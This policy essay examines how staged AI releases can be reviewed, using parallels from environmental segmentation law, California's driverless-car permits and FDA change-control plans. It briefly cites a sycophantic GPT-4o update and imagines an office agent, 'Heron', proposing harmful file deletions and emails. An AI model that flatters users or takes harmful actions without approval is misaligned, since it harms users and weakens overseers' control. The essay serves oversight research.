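A developer cannot hold back its competitors' models. Anthropic predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. OpenAI was faster than that. It reported on June 26 that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one demanding test of exploit writing, while producing about a third as much text. The public could use the model by July 9. Judged by that test, defenders had exclusive access to this level of ability for about three months.

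The restriction may have helped defenders even if competitors were close behind, because a patch continues to work after attackers get a better model. Close competition also gives defenders more reason to start early. OpenAI's release did not end the value of keeping the unrestricted Mythos models from the public, since a hosted model with safeguards that block most hacking requests and detect suspicious accounts is less useful to a criminal than the same model with no restrictions.

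A model with similar abilities and downloadable weights would change the situation much more. Once criminals can download one, withholding a comparable hosted model from ordinary companies will mostly handicap the companies. Defenders should therefore base their plans on when such a model is likely to appear, which may be well before they finish their repairs.

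## How do environmental law and driverless-car permits tell stages from splitting?

Under environmental law, a reviewer should consider the steps of a project together if they depend on one another or if the builder could foresee the later ones from the start. California's permits for driverless cars list the changes that need a new approval, which avoids much of the argument over how steps are related. Both approaches have gaps, and since 2025 the federal environmental rule has become much easier for agencies to satisfy.

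### Why builders split projects

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires US federal agencies to assess environmental effects before they approve certain projects, such as highways and pipelines. An agency often starts with a short assessment. If the agency finds significant effects, it must prepare a full environmental impact statement, which can take years. A builder can therefore save time by splitting a proposal into parts that each seem to have insignificant effects.

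Lawyers call splitting one project into separately reviewed parts "segmentation." Suppose a 40-mile road would destroy 400 acres of wetland. If it is proposed as eight five-mile roads, each would destroy 50 acres, and a reviewer who sees one road at a time may approve all eight without considering the 400-acre total.

Building in phases is often sensible, though, and the law provides an honest way to do it, called tiering. An agency first reviews a whole programme in general terms, then reviews each part in detail once the plans are firm. A transport agency might first study a regional rail network, including its total land use and the alternative of buses, and study each station years later. Under amendments that Congress passed in 2023, a federal agency can rely on the programme review for five years unless important new information appears, and after that must re-evaluate it. California's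 guidelines also bar agencies from using tiering to postpone analysing effects that are already reasonably foreseeable.

Neither kind of federal review is a safety veto, because NEPA only sets out what agencies must examine. An agency that has properly examined a harmful project may still approve it.

### Three tests for splitting

Under the test of independent utility, a reviewer asks whether a part would be worth building if the rest never were. A bypass around a town meets this test even if the government later cancels the highway beyond it, but half a bridge does not. Courts have also considered whether the part has sensible end points and whether building it commits federal money to later parts or rules out alternatives for them. A road that stops at the edge of a park may be useful by itself but leave few ways to extend it without crossing the park.

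Federal regulations used to require agencies to review "connected actions" together. Actions were connected if one triggered another, if one could not go ahead without another, or if both were interdependent parts of a larger action that justified them.

California has a further test, which its Supreme Court set in the 1988 Laurel Heights decision. The University of California was moving research laboratories into part of a San Francisco building. Its environmental review covered only that part, although the university expected to take over the rest when another tenant left. The court ruled that a review must cover a future expansion if it is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the first project and is likely to change that project's scope, nature or environmental effects. The university therefore had to review the expansion even though it had not formally approved it.

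The laboratories could have operated in the first part of the building indefinitely, so they arguably had independent utility. The Laurel Heights test therefore catches some splitting that the first test would miss. But the Laurel Heights test depends on evidence of what the builder expected, which gives builders a reason to keep ambitious plans out of their files.

### One pipeline, four reviews

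The D.C. Circuit applied the federal tests in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014). The Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company owned a line that carried gas from Pennsylvania to New Jersey. The eastern part dated from the 1950s and was almost entirely 24-inch pipe. Between 2010 and 2013 the company laid a larger pipe beside it in four projects, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviewed each one separately.

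| Project | Date | New pipe |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Line | Approved May 2010 | About 130 miles |
| Northeast Supply Diversification | Application November 2010 | 6.8 miles |
| Northeast Upgrade | Application March 2011 | 40 miles |
| MPP | Application December 2011 | 7.9 miles |

The 300 Line project left seven gaps in the new pipe, and three other projects, including the Northeast Upgrade, filled them. In November 2011 FERC assessed the Northeast Upgrade without considering the other three projects and recommended a finding of no significant impact. It approved the project the following May, and environmental groups sued. By their count, the Northeast Upgrade cleared 265 acres of forest, and the four projects together permanently removed 628.

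The court rejected FERC's argument that each project stood alone because each had its own shipping contracts. FERC's own policy required the company to find customers before expanding, so contracts would have existed however finely the company divided the work. No customer took gas from the Northeast Upgrade alone, because gas entered at one end of the line and passed through every section.

The projects also depended on each other financially. The 300 Line project added 350,000 dekatherms of gas a day (a dekatherm is roughly 1,000 cubic feet) with 130 miles of pipe. The Northeast Upgrade added 636,000 with only 40 miles, almost six times as much gas per mile. The company had told FERC that the earlier, more expensive work made this cheap expansion possible.

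FERC also said that one end point was no more logical than another. The court replied that, on this reasoning, FERC could have approved the pipeline in one-foot sections.

FERC's best argument was that an agency does not have to review projects nobody has proposed yet. The court accepted that principle, but the 300 Line project was under construction while FERC reviewed the Northeast Upgrade, and the other two applications were each pending for about six months of that review. The court said the timing would have supported FERC if ten years had separated the first project from the third.

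Tennessee Gas said it had not known in 2010 that it would upgrade the whole line. The court accepted that this might be true but still ruled against FERC, because the connections between the projects were obvious by the time FERC reviewed the Northeast Upgrade. A reviewer can therefore find segmentation without proving that anyone planned it.

The remedy was weak. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back for more analysis in June 2014, after the company had built the pipeline. Judge Brown, who agreed with only part of the ruling, wrote that because several projects were complete, the finding of segmentation could only lead to a more thorough study of their combined effects.

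### What changed in 2025

In May 2025 the US Supreme Court made such cases harder to win. Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that the D.C. Circuit had rejected the environmental review because it did not analyze the extra drilling and refining that the railway would make possible. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. It held that an agency need not analyze the effects of separate projects, especially ones outside its authority, and that courts must give agencies substantial deference about where one project ends and another begins.

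The White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its NEPA regulations in February 2025 and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. Those regulations contained the rule on connected actions that the D.C. Circuit had applied to the pipeline.

NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, found that agencies had a 92% success rate in 13 rulings published after Seven County. Mallen, in *DC Circuit Embraces Seven County in FERC Pipeline Review Proceeding*, describes an August 2025 case in which FERC had approved 1,000 feet of pipeline across the Mexican border. The court rejected complaints that FERC should have looked more broadly at a 155-mile line leading there.

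A Fifth Circuit decision is closer to Delaware Riverkeeper, because FERC had authority over both parts. According to *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), FERC reviewed a pipeline expansion without including compressor replacements it had already approved. The court accepted this as a "manageable line".

The rule against segmentation still exists. According to the American Bar Association's *Environmental law in the 2024-25 Supreme Court term*, courts can require a joint analysis of projects that are "interrelated and close in time and place" and form a single project under one agency's authority. Four upgrades to the same pipeline, all reviewed by FERC within about two years, might still qualify. But a court would now defer more to FERC, and FERC would probably explain its choice better.

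NEPA itself is still in force, as are individual agencies' procedures. In June 2025, Kranz and Perls cited the Federal Highway Administration's own rule, which still required projects to have logical end points and independent utility. Laurel Heights is unaffected because it was decided under California law.

Seven County can reasonably be defended, because an agency that had to study everything a project might lead to might never finish. Kranz and Perls acknowledge that expanding reviews had frustrated builders, including those whose projects would help the environment. The harder problem arises when nobody is responsible for reviewing the whole. *NEPA's Shrinking Horizon* argues that the decision replaced a test of what an agency could foresee with one of what it has the power to regulate. The Supreme Court assumed that other agencies would review the drilling and refining, but Kranz and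 Perls object that it offered no evidence for this and that some of those projects may be exempt from review.

### Driverless cars in three stages

California has overseen the staged release of one kind of AI system, the self-driving car, for more than a decade, with a state agency controlling entry to each stage. CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) reports that rules for testing the cars with a human driver took effect in September 2014. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could issue permits for driverless testing and public use from April 2018.

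The California DMV tightened the requirements in April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A company begins with a test driver in the seat. After 50,000 miles it can apply to test without one, and after another 50,000 it can apply for commercial deployment. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

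The mileage requirement can expose a car that is plainly not ready, but it is too short to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. If a car completes 50,000 miles without a serious crash, the DMV can be 95% confident only that such crashes happen less than about once every 17,000 miles. The US has roughly one road death per 80 million miles driven. Most of the assurance must therefore come from the safety case and from monitoring the cars after approval.

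The rules are better at preventing companies from launching a service under another name. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment as any operation on public roads outside an authorized testing programme, so a company cannot avoid review by calling its service a preview. Under the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, members of the public may ride in a test car only if they pay nothing. According to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, passenger services also need a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which in turn requires one from the DMV.

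A company with a deployment permit needs new approval before it changes the type of road, the geographic area, the hours of operation, the vehicle model or the level of automation. It must first drive another 25,000 test miles and update its safety case. It also needs approval to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour above the permitted speed. Because increases are measured from the speed on the permit, two increases of 10 miles per hour would trigger a review, even though neither would alone.

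The list does not include fleet size or software updates. If a company with permission to run 100 cars in San Francisco expanded to 1,000 there, the increase alone would apparently not require a permit amendment, though the safety case may include an expected fleet size and the DMV can order a reduction. Growth in scale alone can therefore avoid formal approval, as it often does with AI models.

### Sending a company back a stage

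General Motors subsidiary Cruise lost its driverless permits in 2023. That August, the utilities commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

On October 2 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck the pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so in effect the DMV returned it to the first stage.

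The DMV also said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not initially showing officials the footage of the dragging. Cruise insisted it had played the full video. Later, a law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play it over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. An outside reviewer with the power to stop a company may still depend on it for the facts, as OpenAI's directors did. Misrepresentation is still a ground for immediate suspension under the current rules.

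On November 11, 2026, the DMV took a narrower step against Waymo, barring its driverless cars from California's freeways but still letting them carry passengers on city streets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that another had appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break.

The order applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can apparently still test on freeways with a driver, which would be a sensible way to collect evidence for a return. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where California's order did not apply. This was its second such halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

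Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the Highway 101 site, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The DMV could still act because its rules allow an immediate restriction where there is a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. It could also point to a pattern, since Waymo cars had driven into construction zones in May and the restrictions and repairs that followed had not solved the problem.

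Barring Waymo's cars from freeways was a reasonable response to the danger they posed to road workers, because it addressed that danger and left most of the service running. Waymo can argue that the ban makes people less safe, since the company's own analyses have found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that advantage extends to freeways, some passengers who switch to ordinary cars will face a higher risk. But a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone isn't included in the crash count, so Waymo's cars could have a low average crash rate and still seriously endanger road workers.

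To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must submit data showing that it has fixed the problem. Once satisfied, the DMV must lift the restriction. The rule does not set a required number of miles or of safe passes through construction zones. Because the repairs made after the May incidents failed, the DMV has good reason to ask for a demanding test.

### What carries over to AI models

Laurel Heights adapts well to AI. Suppose a company's March product plan includes letting a new model browse the web and send email in September. The reviewing body should consider those features in March, even if nobody has formally approved them. It can use a form of tiering, reviewing the whole plan in general terms first and each feature in detail once engineers have built it.

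The independent utility test is less helpful because nearly every software update would pass it. A chatbot is useful without email access, and email access is useful without a code tool. A company could also argue, as FERC did, that each feature has its own customers. The reviewing body would learn more by asking whether the features create new risks when combined.

Authority over an AI system can also be divided. One company may train a model while another builds it into a product and a third connects it to customers' files. If each reviews only what it controls, a risk created by the combination can fall outside all three reviews, much as the drilling fell outside the review of the Utah railway.

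But a general model, unlike a pipeline, has no finished form that a reviewer can assess in advance, because customers keep finding uses for it that its developer did not plan. A review of the whole release therefore has to set limits on who has access, which tools the model can use and how much it can do without supervision.

Harm from cars is also easier to count and locate than harm from AI models. The DMV can compare crashes per mile and remove one type of road from a permit. AI use has no unit of exposure as good as the mile, since one session may be a brief question and another a week of unsupervised programming. People harmed by a model may be in another country and may never learn that a model was involved, so a regulator could miss a pattern as clear as the one in the construction zones.

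The DMV can also restrict Waymo because the company still controls its cars, as a developer controls a model it hosts. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a finding that it split the release would come too late to undo it, just as the pipeline ruling came too late to save the forest.

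## What separates a legitimate staged plan from piecemeal evasion?

A staged plan is legitimate when the body that can refuse the release judges the whole plan before the first stage, and access widens only when that body agrees. If either feature is missing, the release can reach everyone without a proper decision, whatever the people running it intended. Clear questions for each stage and conditions fixed in advance make a plan better at preventing harm, but a plan can lack them without evading the veto.

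### Why structure is a better test than motive

Motives often become known too late to help. In 2026, more than two years after GPT-4 Turbo's release, Mira Murati testified about what Sam Altman had told her about the model. But a reviewing body can examine a plan's structure before anyone uses the model, by checking who gets which information, who decides, and what happens if nobody decides.

Motive is also a poor guide to danger. Ten changes that each carry a 0.9% risk create the same total risk whether a manager split them up on purpose or nobody thought to add up the risks. An executive who resents safety reviews can do little damage if the release cannot go ahead without one.

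Motive still matters when deciding whom to punish and how closely to watch a company next time. A company can pass a test of structure with an excellent plan that it ignores, so reviewers also need evidence of what happened at the gates. Some honest teams will fail the test because they never wrote their plan down. Reviewers should ask these teams to write one, which may take a few days, without accusing them of anything.

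### What the reviewing body needs

Before the first stage, the company should tell the reviewing body what it plans for the final release, including how many people will have the model, which tools the model will use, how much it will do without supervision and whether the company will publish the weights. Otherwise the body may approve a harmless trial without knowing what it is for. Ziosi and colleagues warn that developers may game the thresholds and definitions that regulators use to classify AI systems. A company gains less from calling a release a "preview" if the reviewing body already knows what will follow.

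The evidence for a legitimate staged plan is a submission dated before the first stage. The reviewing body can check this submission against the company's other plans. If it describes a trial with 1,000 users but the company has already rented enough computing power for 10 million, the company should explain the difference.

The body should also measure risk from a fixed baseline, normally the situation before the first stage. According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. They warn that shifting baselines can hide a rise in absolute risk. The documents for each gate should therefore show the estimated total increase in risk since the start alongside the increase since the last stage. The total will be rough, because developers' safety frameworks mostly judge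 each risk separately and don't explain how to combine them, and it is hard to add a risk of cyberattacks to a risk of lost privacy. Even so, it can show when small increases have added up to a large one.

A release should stay at its current stage until the reviewing body approves the next one. A stage should not begin just because its date arrived or the reviewing body was too busy to meet. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly retrains a small language model and follows a simple version of this rule. A new version must pass four checks before release, and a check that nobody ran counts as a failure. In a company, access controls are the best evidence of whether the rule is followed. If a product manager can raise the limit on users without the reviewing body's approval, the release expands by default in practice.

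Finally, the reviewing body needs the data and the power to refuse at every gate. It should get incident reports and test results directly, because a body that depends on management's summary can refuse a release only over problems management chooses to describe. Outsiders should at least be able to find out which body decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for reporting on its governance, because the developer's framework described a fairly clear process but gave too little detail about which bodies took part.

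A regulator can refuse approval without ending the project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new regulatory institutions, suggests that an unsatisfied regulator could require more tests, more safeguards or further training of the model. A regulator with these options will probably find it easier to refuse than one that can only approve or cancel the project.

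### What each stage needs

Each stage should be designed to answer a specific question, with monitoring that could detect the answer. Otherwise a company can count a quiet month as evidence of safety even if it could not have detected the problem that month. The small trial of the GPT-4o update had this flaw because it measured whether users liked the model. A good plan states the question, the number of sessions needed to answer it, and the harms the stage cannot detect. The company can check its monitoring by planting known failures in test accounts. If the monitors find only six out of ten, the true number of failures is probably higher than the number reported.

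The company should fix the conditions for advancing, holding and rolling back before any results arrive. People who have worked on a product for a year will find reasons to accept a disappointing result, and many of those reasons will sound good. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, found that one developer originally promised not to release a model externally if it reached a "high" level of risk. A later version allowed release if safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower, a change the developer disclosed in its change log. Another edit removed a numerical anchor from the definition of a dangerous capability.

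A condition may need to change because it was badly designed, but the reviewing body should approve the change, preferably before anyone has seen the results it will apply to. The condition should also leave a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's Code of Practice requires one, to allow for tests that underestimate a model, improvements after the assessment and safeguards that fail. They also report that developers often leave it out.

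The last requirement is that each stage risk only harm that is reversible or that society can bear. A gate after the stage can't prevent a disaster that happens during it. Other industries define how much risk is bearable. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, which is only a proxy for how likely it is to hurt people.

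A company can show that it has limited exposure by writing down the worst plausible outcome of a stage, including harm to people who never agreed to take part, and by rehearsing a rollback. During the rehearsal, it may find that switching off a model takes two days when it had assumed ten minutes.

### One model, two plans

Suppose a company has built a model called Heron, which works inside its customers' office software. Heron can edit and delete files and send email. The company hosts the model and plans to release it in four stages, nine weeks apart.

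| Start | People with access | Expected tasks in nine weeks | Who approves deletions and emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | 200 | 20,000 | The user |
| May 4 | 2,000 | 200,000 | The user |
| July 6 | 20,000 | 2 million | Nobody |
| September 7 | 200,000 | 20 million | Nobody |

Now imagine two ways of running this release.

Under the gated plan, the reviewing body sees the whole table in February. It notices that Heron will act without asking from July, so it wants to know how often Heron proposes something seriously harmful while users can still say no. The company agrees to log and check Heron's proposals. To advance in July, it must show fewer than one seriously harmful proposal in 10,000 tasks. Otherwise the release stays at its current stage, and if the rate is above one in 1,000, it returns to the first 200 people. Each date is the earliest that a stage can start, and all risk estimates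 start from February.

Under the timetable plan, the reviewing body can veto the "launch", which the company defines as the September stage. Until then, the product team makes the decisions, tracking crashes and customer satisfaction and comparing each stage with the one before.

Both versions pass the first gate. In March and April, Heron makes one seriously harmful proposal in 20,000 tasks, and the user rejects it. Expanding to 2,000 people in May seems reasonable either way, because users will still have to approve every deletion and email.

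In June a customer reports that Heron tried to delete a folder that another department was using. Engineers search the logs and find 60 such proposals in 200,000 tasks, or three in 10,000. Users rejected all of them, so nobody has lost anything.

The plans diverge at the July gate. Under the gated plan, a rate of three in 10,000 is over the limit, so Heron stays with 2,000 users, and the reviewing body doesn't have to prove that the next stage would be dangerous. The engineers retrain the model and repeat the test. By the 3/n rule, about 30,000 tasks without a serious proposal would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. These users complete that many in about ten days, so the delay is about ten days plus retraining time.

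Under the timetable plan, the team also takes the report seriously. But customers are happy, no one has been harmed and users caught every mistake, so the team schedules a repair for the autumn and goes ahead on July 6, when users lose the ability to reject proposals. At the same rate, two million tasks will include about 600 harmful deletions and emails before September, and switching Heron off won't recall the emails it has already sent.

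The reviewing body first votes in September, on whether to give 200,000 people a product that 20,000 already use. The team can truthfully tell the reviewers that the features haven't changed since July.

If no warning had appeared, the two releases would have reached the same audiences on the same dates, and an outsider would have needed the February documents to tell them apart.

### Which criteria are essential?

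One way to find out is to remove them from the gated plan one at a time.

If the committee had seen only the first two stages, it would have had little reason to ask about proposals that users reject. If it had compared July with May, it might have seen only that a service that had harmed no one had grown tenfold. If expansion had been the default, it would have gone ahead even if the committee was still arguing on July 6. And the committee could not have acted on the 60 proposals without both the data and the power to refuse. In each case, Heron could have reached 20,000 people without a proper decision about the whole release. Four criteria are therefore essential: the reviewing body sees the whole planned path, it compares each stage with a fixed baseline, nothing expands without approval, and the reviewing body has the data and the power to refuse.

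The company could have left out the one-in-10,000 condition and still had a legitimate plan. The reviewing body would have looked at the 60 proposals and decided for itself, though under more pressure to be lenient. If the company had asked a worse question in the second stage, the reviewing body would have judged the whole plan on poor evidence, which is bad safety practice but not evasion.

Limiting exposure is usually in the second group too, but it becomes essential when a stage could cause irreversible or intolerable harm, because no later gate can make up for that harm. For example, if a plan's first stage is publishing the weights, the remaining stages hardly matter.

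### Can anyone foresee the whole path?

One objection is that developers don't know in March what they will want to release in September, because customers find new uses and a competitor's product can change a company's plans in a week.

But the reviewing body can work without an accurate forecast as long as it has the company's current intentions and some outer limits, such as no more than 200,000 users and no access to payment systems. Tiering can leave the details of each stage until later. If the company wants to go outside the limits, it submits a revised path, and the reviewing body adds the new risk to the total since February.

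A more serious version of this objection is that a body that has approved the entire path may feel committed to it and be too confident in its first judgment. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar point about safety cases, which California also requires for driverless cars. Engineers designed safety cases for mature technologies. Such cases are less useful when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and they may create a false sense of safety because they cannot rule out unknown risks.

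For that reason, the February approval should cover only the first stage. Seeing the whole plan lets the reviewing body choose the right questions and object early if the final stage is unacceptable, but it shouldn't entitle the company to reach that stage.

### Does every small change need a review?

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that developers update their models almost weekly, and that some updates are closer to bug fixes than to new features. A committee that held a full hearing on every update would soon have no time for other work, and would probably start approving updates without reading them.

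American medical regulators had a similar problem with devices that use AI. A manufacturer might want to retrain its software whenever it gets better data, but significant changes to a device normally need a new application. In December 2022 Congress gave a legal basis to the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews them along with the device. Under the U.S. Code, a change that is consistent with an approved plan does not need a new application.

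In the plan described in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their impact. Changes outside the plan don't get its exemption from a new submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarized the guidance, note that it details when a manufacturer must still make one.

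The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its approved plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to work faster, provided that it still finds enough of the real cancers and doesn't raise too many false alarms. An update that makes it 20% faster with equivalent accuracy can therefore go ahead. Using the system with a different dose of the imaging drug needs a new application, because the plan doesn't mention doses and the change could significantly affect safety.

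Several of the detailed rules match the criteria for staged release. In its 2024 guidance, since replaced by a 2025 edition, the FDA recommended testing a changed device against both the original version and the most recent one. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer records it and does not make the change. The manufacturer should also consider the combined effect of all planned changes. The FDA must explicitly approve a plan. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will generally be selling an illegal product, which the FDA can seize.

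The law also deals with the moving baseline. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. For that comparison, a manufacturer can use only the version of the existing device that the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. If the FDA later clears a device that includes the changes, manufacturers can then compare against that version. The baseline can therefore move only after a review, which seems a good rule for AI releases too. One weakness is that when the manufacturer next applies, the FDA doesn't intend to re-examine whether changes made under a plan were adequate.

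Manufacturers have used these plans for real updates. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a change to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, and researchers also checked that it did no worse than the previous version for particular patient groups.

But most AI medical devices still have no such plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the agency authorized in 2024, or about 17%. The count doesn't show whether the other manufacturers expected few changes or found a plan too hard to write. Some surgeons want plans to be used more widely. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns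 that without well-designed plans, reviews could become a bottleneck that keeps improvements from reaching patients.

The approach is harder to apply to a general AI model. The FDA recommends keeping to a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the device must keep its intended use. A cancer-detection system has one intended use, while a chatbot has thousands, and retraining it for one can affect the others.

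*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) measured this problem in language models. It proposes that a developer declare which requests an update should affect, then test whether the model's behavior also changes on other requests. Updates meant for medicine or law also changed answers in other fields, and ordinary accuracy tests missed these changes. Suppose a medical update changes 100 out of 1,000 legal answers, correcting 50 and making 50 others wrong. The average score stays the same, but 50 people who would have received correct legal advice now get bad advice.

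A reviewing body can approve some changes to an AI model in advance, but it should require tests well outside the area the developer meant to change. For Heron, it might let engineers fix bugs, tighten filters and retrain on new data, provided each version passes the original tests and the total added risk stays below a limit. It would decide separately on new tools, new kinds of customers, less supervision and publishing the weights. If 45 of 50 updates in a year fell within the limits, the body would examine the other five individually and regularly check the total added risk.

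### Can a company write conditions it is sure to pass?

Yes, and it may do so without meaning to, because the people who know a model best tend to write tests for problems they have already solved.

The reviewing body can make evasion harder by approving the conditions itself and having outsiders propose some of them. It can also test the conditions against past failures. Conditions that would have allowed the sycophantic GPT-4o update are too weak for a similar product.

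None of this will catch every weak condition, so passing should never guarantee approval. The release holds automatically if the model misses a condition, but the reviewing body can also refuse a model that meets them all, for a reason the conditions don't cover. If a company could demand approval after passing its own tests, the body could do no more than check the results. Developers will complain, with some justification, that this discretion is unpredictable, and the body should have to give written reasons when it uses it.

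### Would a strict veto backfire?

A strict veto gives people a reason to avoid it. If a review takes six months, product teams will call a new model an update, keep it inside the company, or go ahead without approval, as Microsoft did when it tested GPT-4 in Bing in India.

This is a good argument for fast reviews, changes approved in advance, and limits that can loosen as evidence arrives, such as the adaptive speed limits Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. It is a weaker argument for dropping the veto, since a company whose staff would evade a strict review may not take an advisory one seriously either.

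When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it raised the worry that a developer who waits will lose ground to less careful rivals. This worry is harder to answer. A ten-day delay, as with Heron, probably won't have this effect, but a six-month delay could.

This objection concerns how much risk to accept, and doesn't justify keeping the total risk from a company's reviewing body. The body can take competition into account, and might reasonably approve a risky release because criminals can already download something equivalent. But it should make that decision openly, after reviewing the whole plan. If careful review really would put a company too far behind its competitors, the best remedy is for a regulator to require the same gates of every developer. That rule would not bind developers in other countries, so some of the disadvantage would remain.

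### Hard cases

If someone discovers a way around a model's safeguards, the company should be able to make an urgent fix within hours, without waiting for the reviewing body to meet. It should never need approval to roll back a release. For other changes that only remove access or tighten a safeguard, the reviewing body can give authorization in advance and examine each change within a few days.

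The difficulty comes when the company wants to relax an emergency measure. After OpenAI paused its long-running model in 2026, it made its new safeguards deliberately conservative at first, then adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. That order is sensible, but each adjustment could let through some harmful actions as well as harmless ones. The reviewing body should therefore spend more time on the adjustments than on the original safeguards.

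Some urgent changes widen access. For example, a company might discover that its model can find a serious flaw in hospital software and want to give the model to 500 hospitals that night. One named member of the reviewing body could approve this for, say, 14 days. Access would then end unless the full body agreed to extend it.

A company may also have a good reason to start a stage early. Heron's 2,000 users might complete their 200,000 tasks in four weeks instead of nine. If the current stage was meant to measure how often Heron proposes something harmful, waiting five more weeks would add little, and the reviewing body can agree to go faster. It can refuse if the stage was meant to test whether employees stop checking Heron's work once they trust it, because four weeks may not be long enough to find out, however many tasks they complete. A company that widens access before the reviewing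 body agrees has skipped the gate, even if its reason was excellent.

The last case is a plan that has never paused. Perhaps the models were safe, or perhaps the conditions were too easy to meet or the monitoring missed things. A short record can't show which. Suppose a demanding plan has a one-in-five chance of pausing at each gate. It will pass four gates without a pause about 41% of the time, so four smooth stages are no cause for suspicion. It will pass 20 gates without a pause only about 1% of the time, so a reviewer should look more closely at a plan with that record.

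The reviewer can look for near misses, requests for more data and planted failures that the monitors caught. The reviewer can also ask what result would have stopped the release, which OpenAI never specified for GPT-2. An unbroken run of approvals is much easier to believe if the company can produce a document, dated before the stage began, that names a plausible result that would have made it stop.
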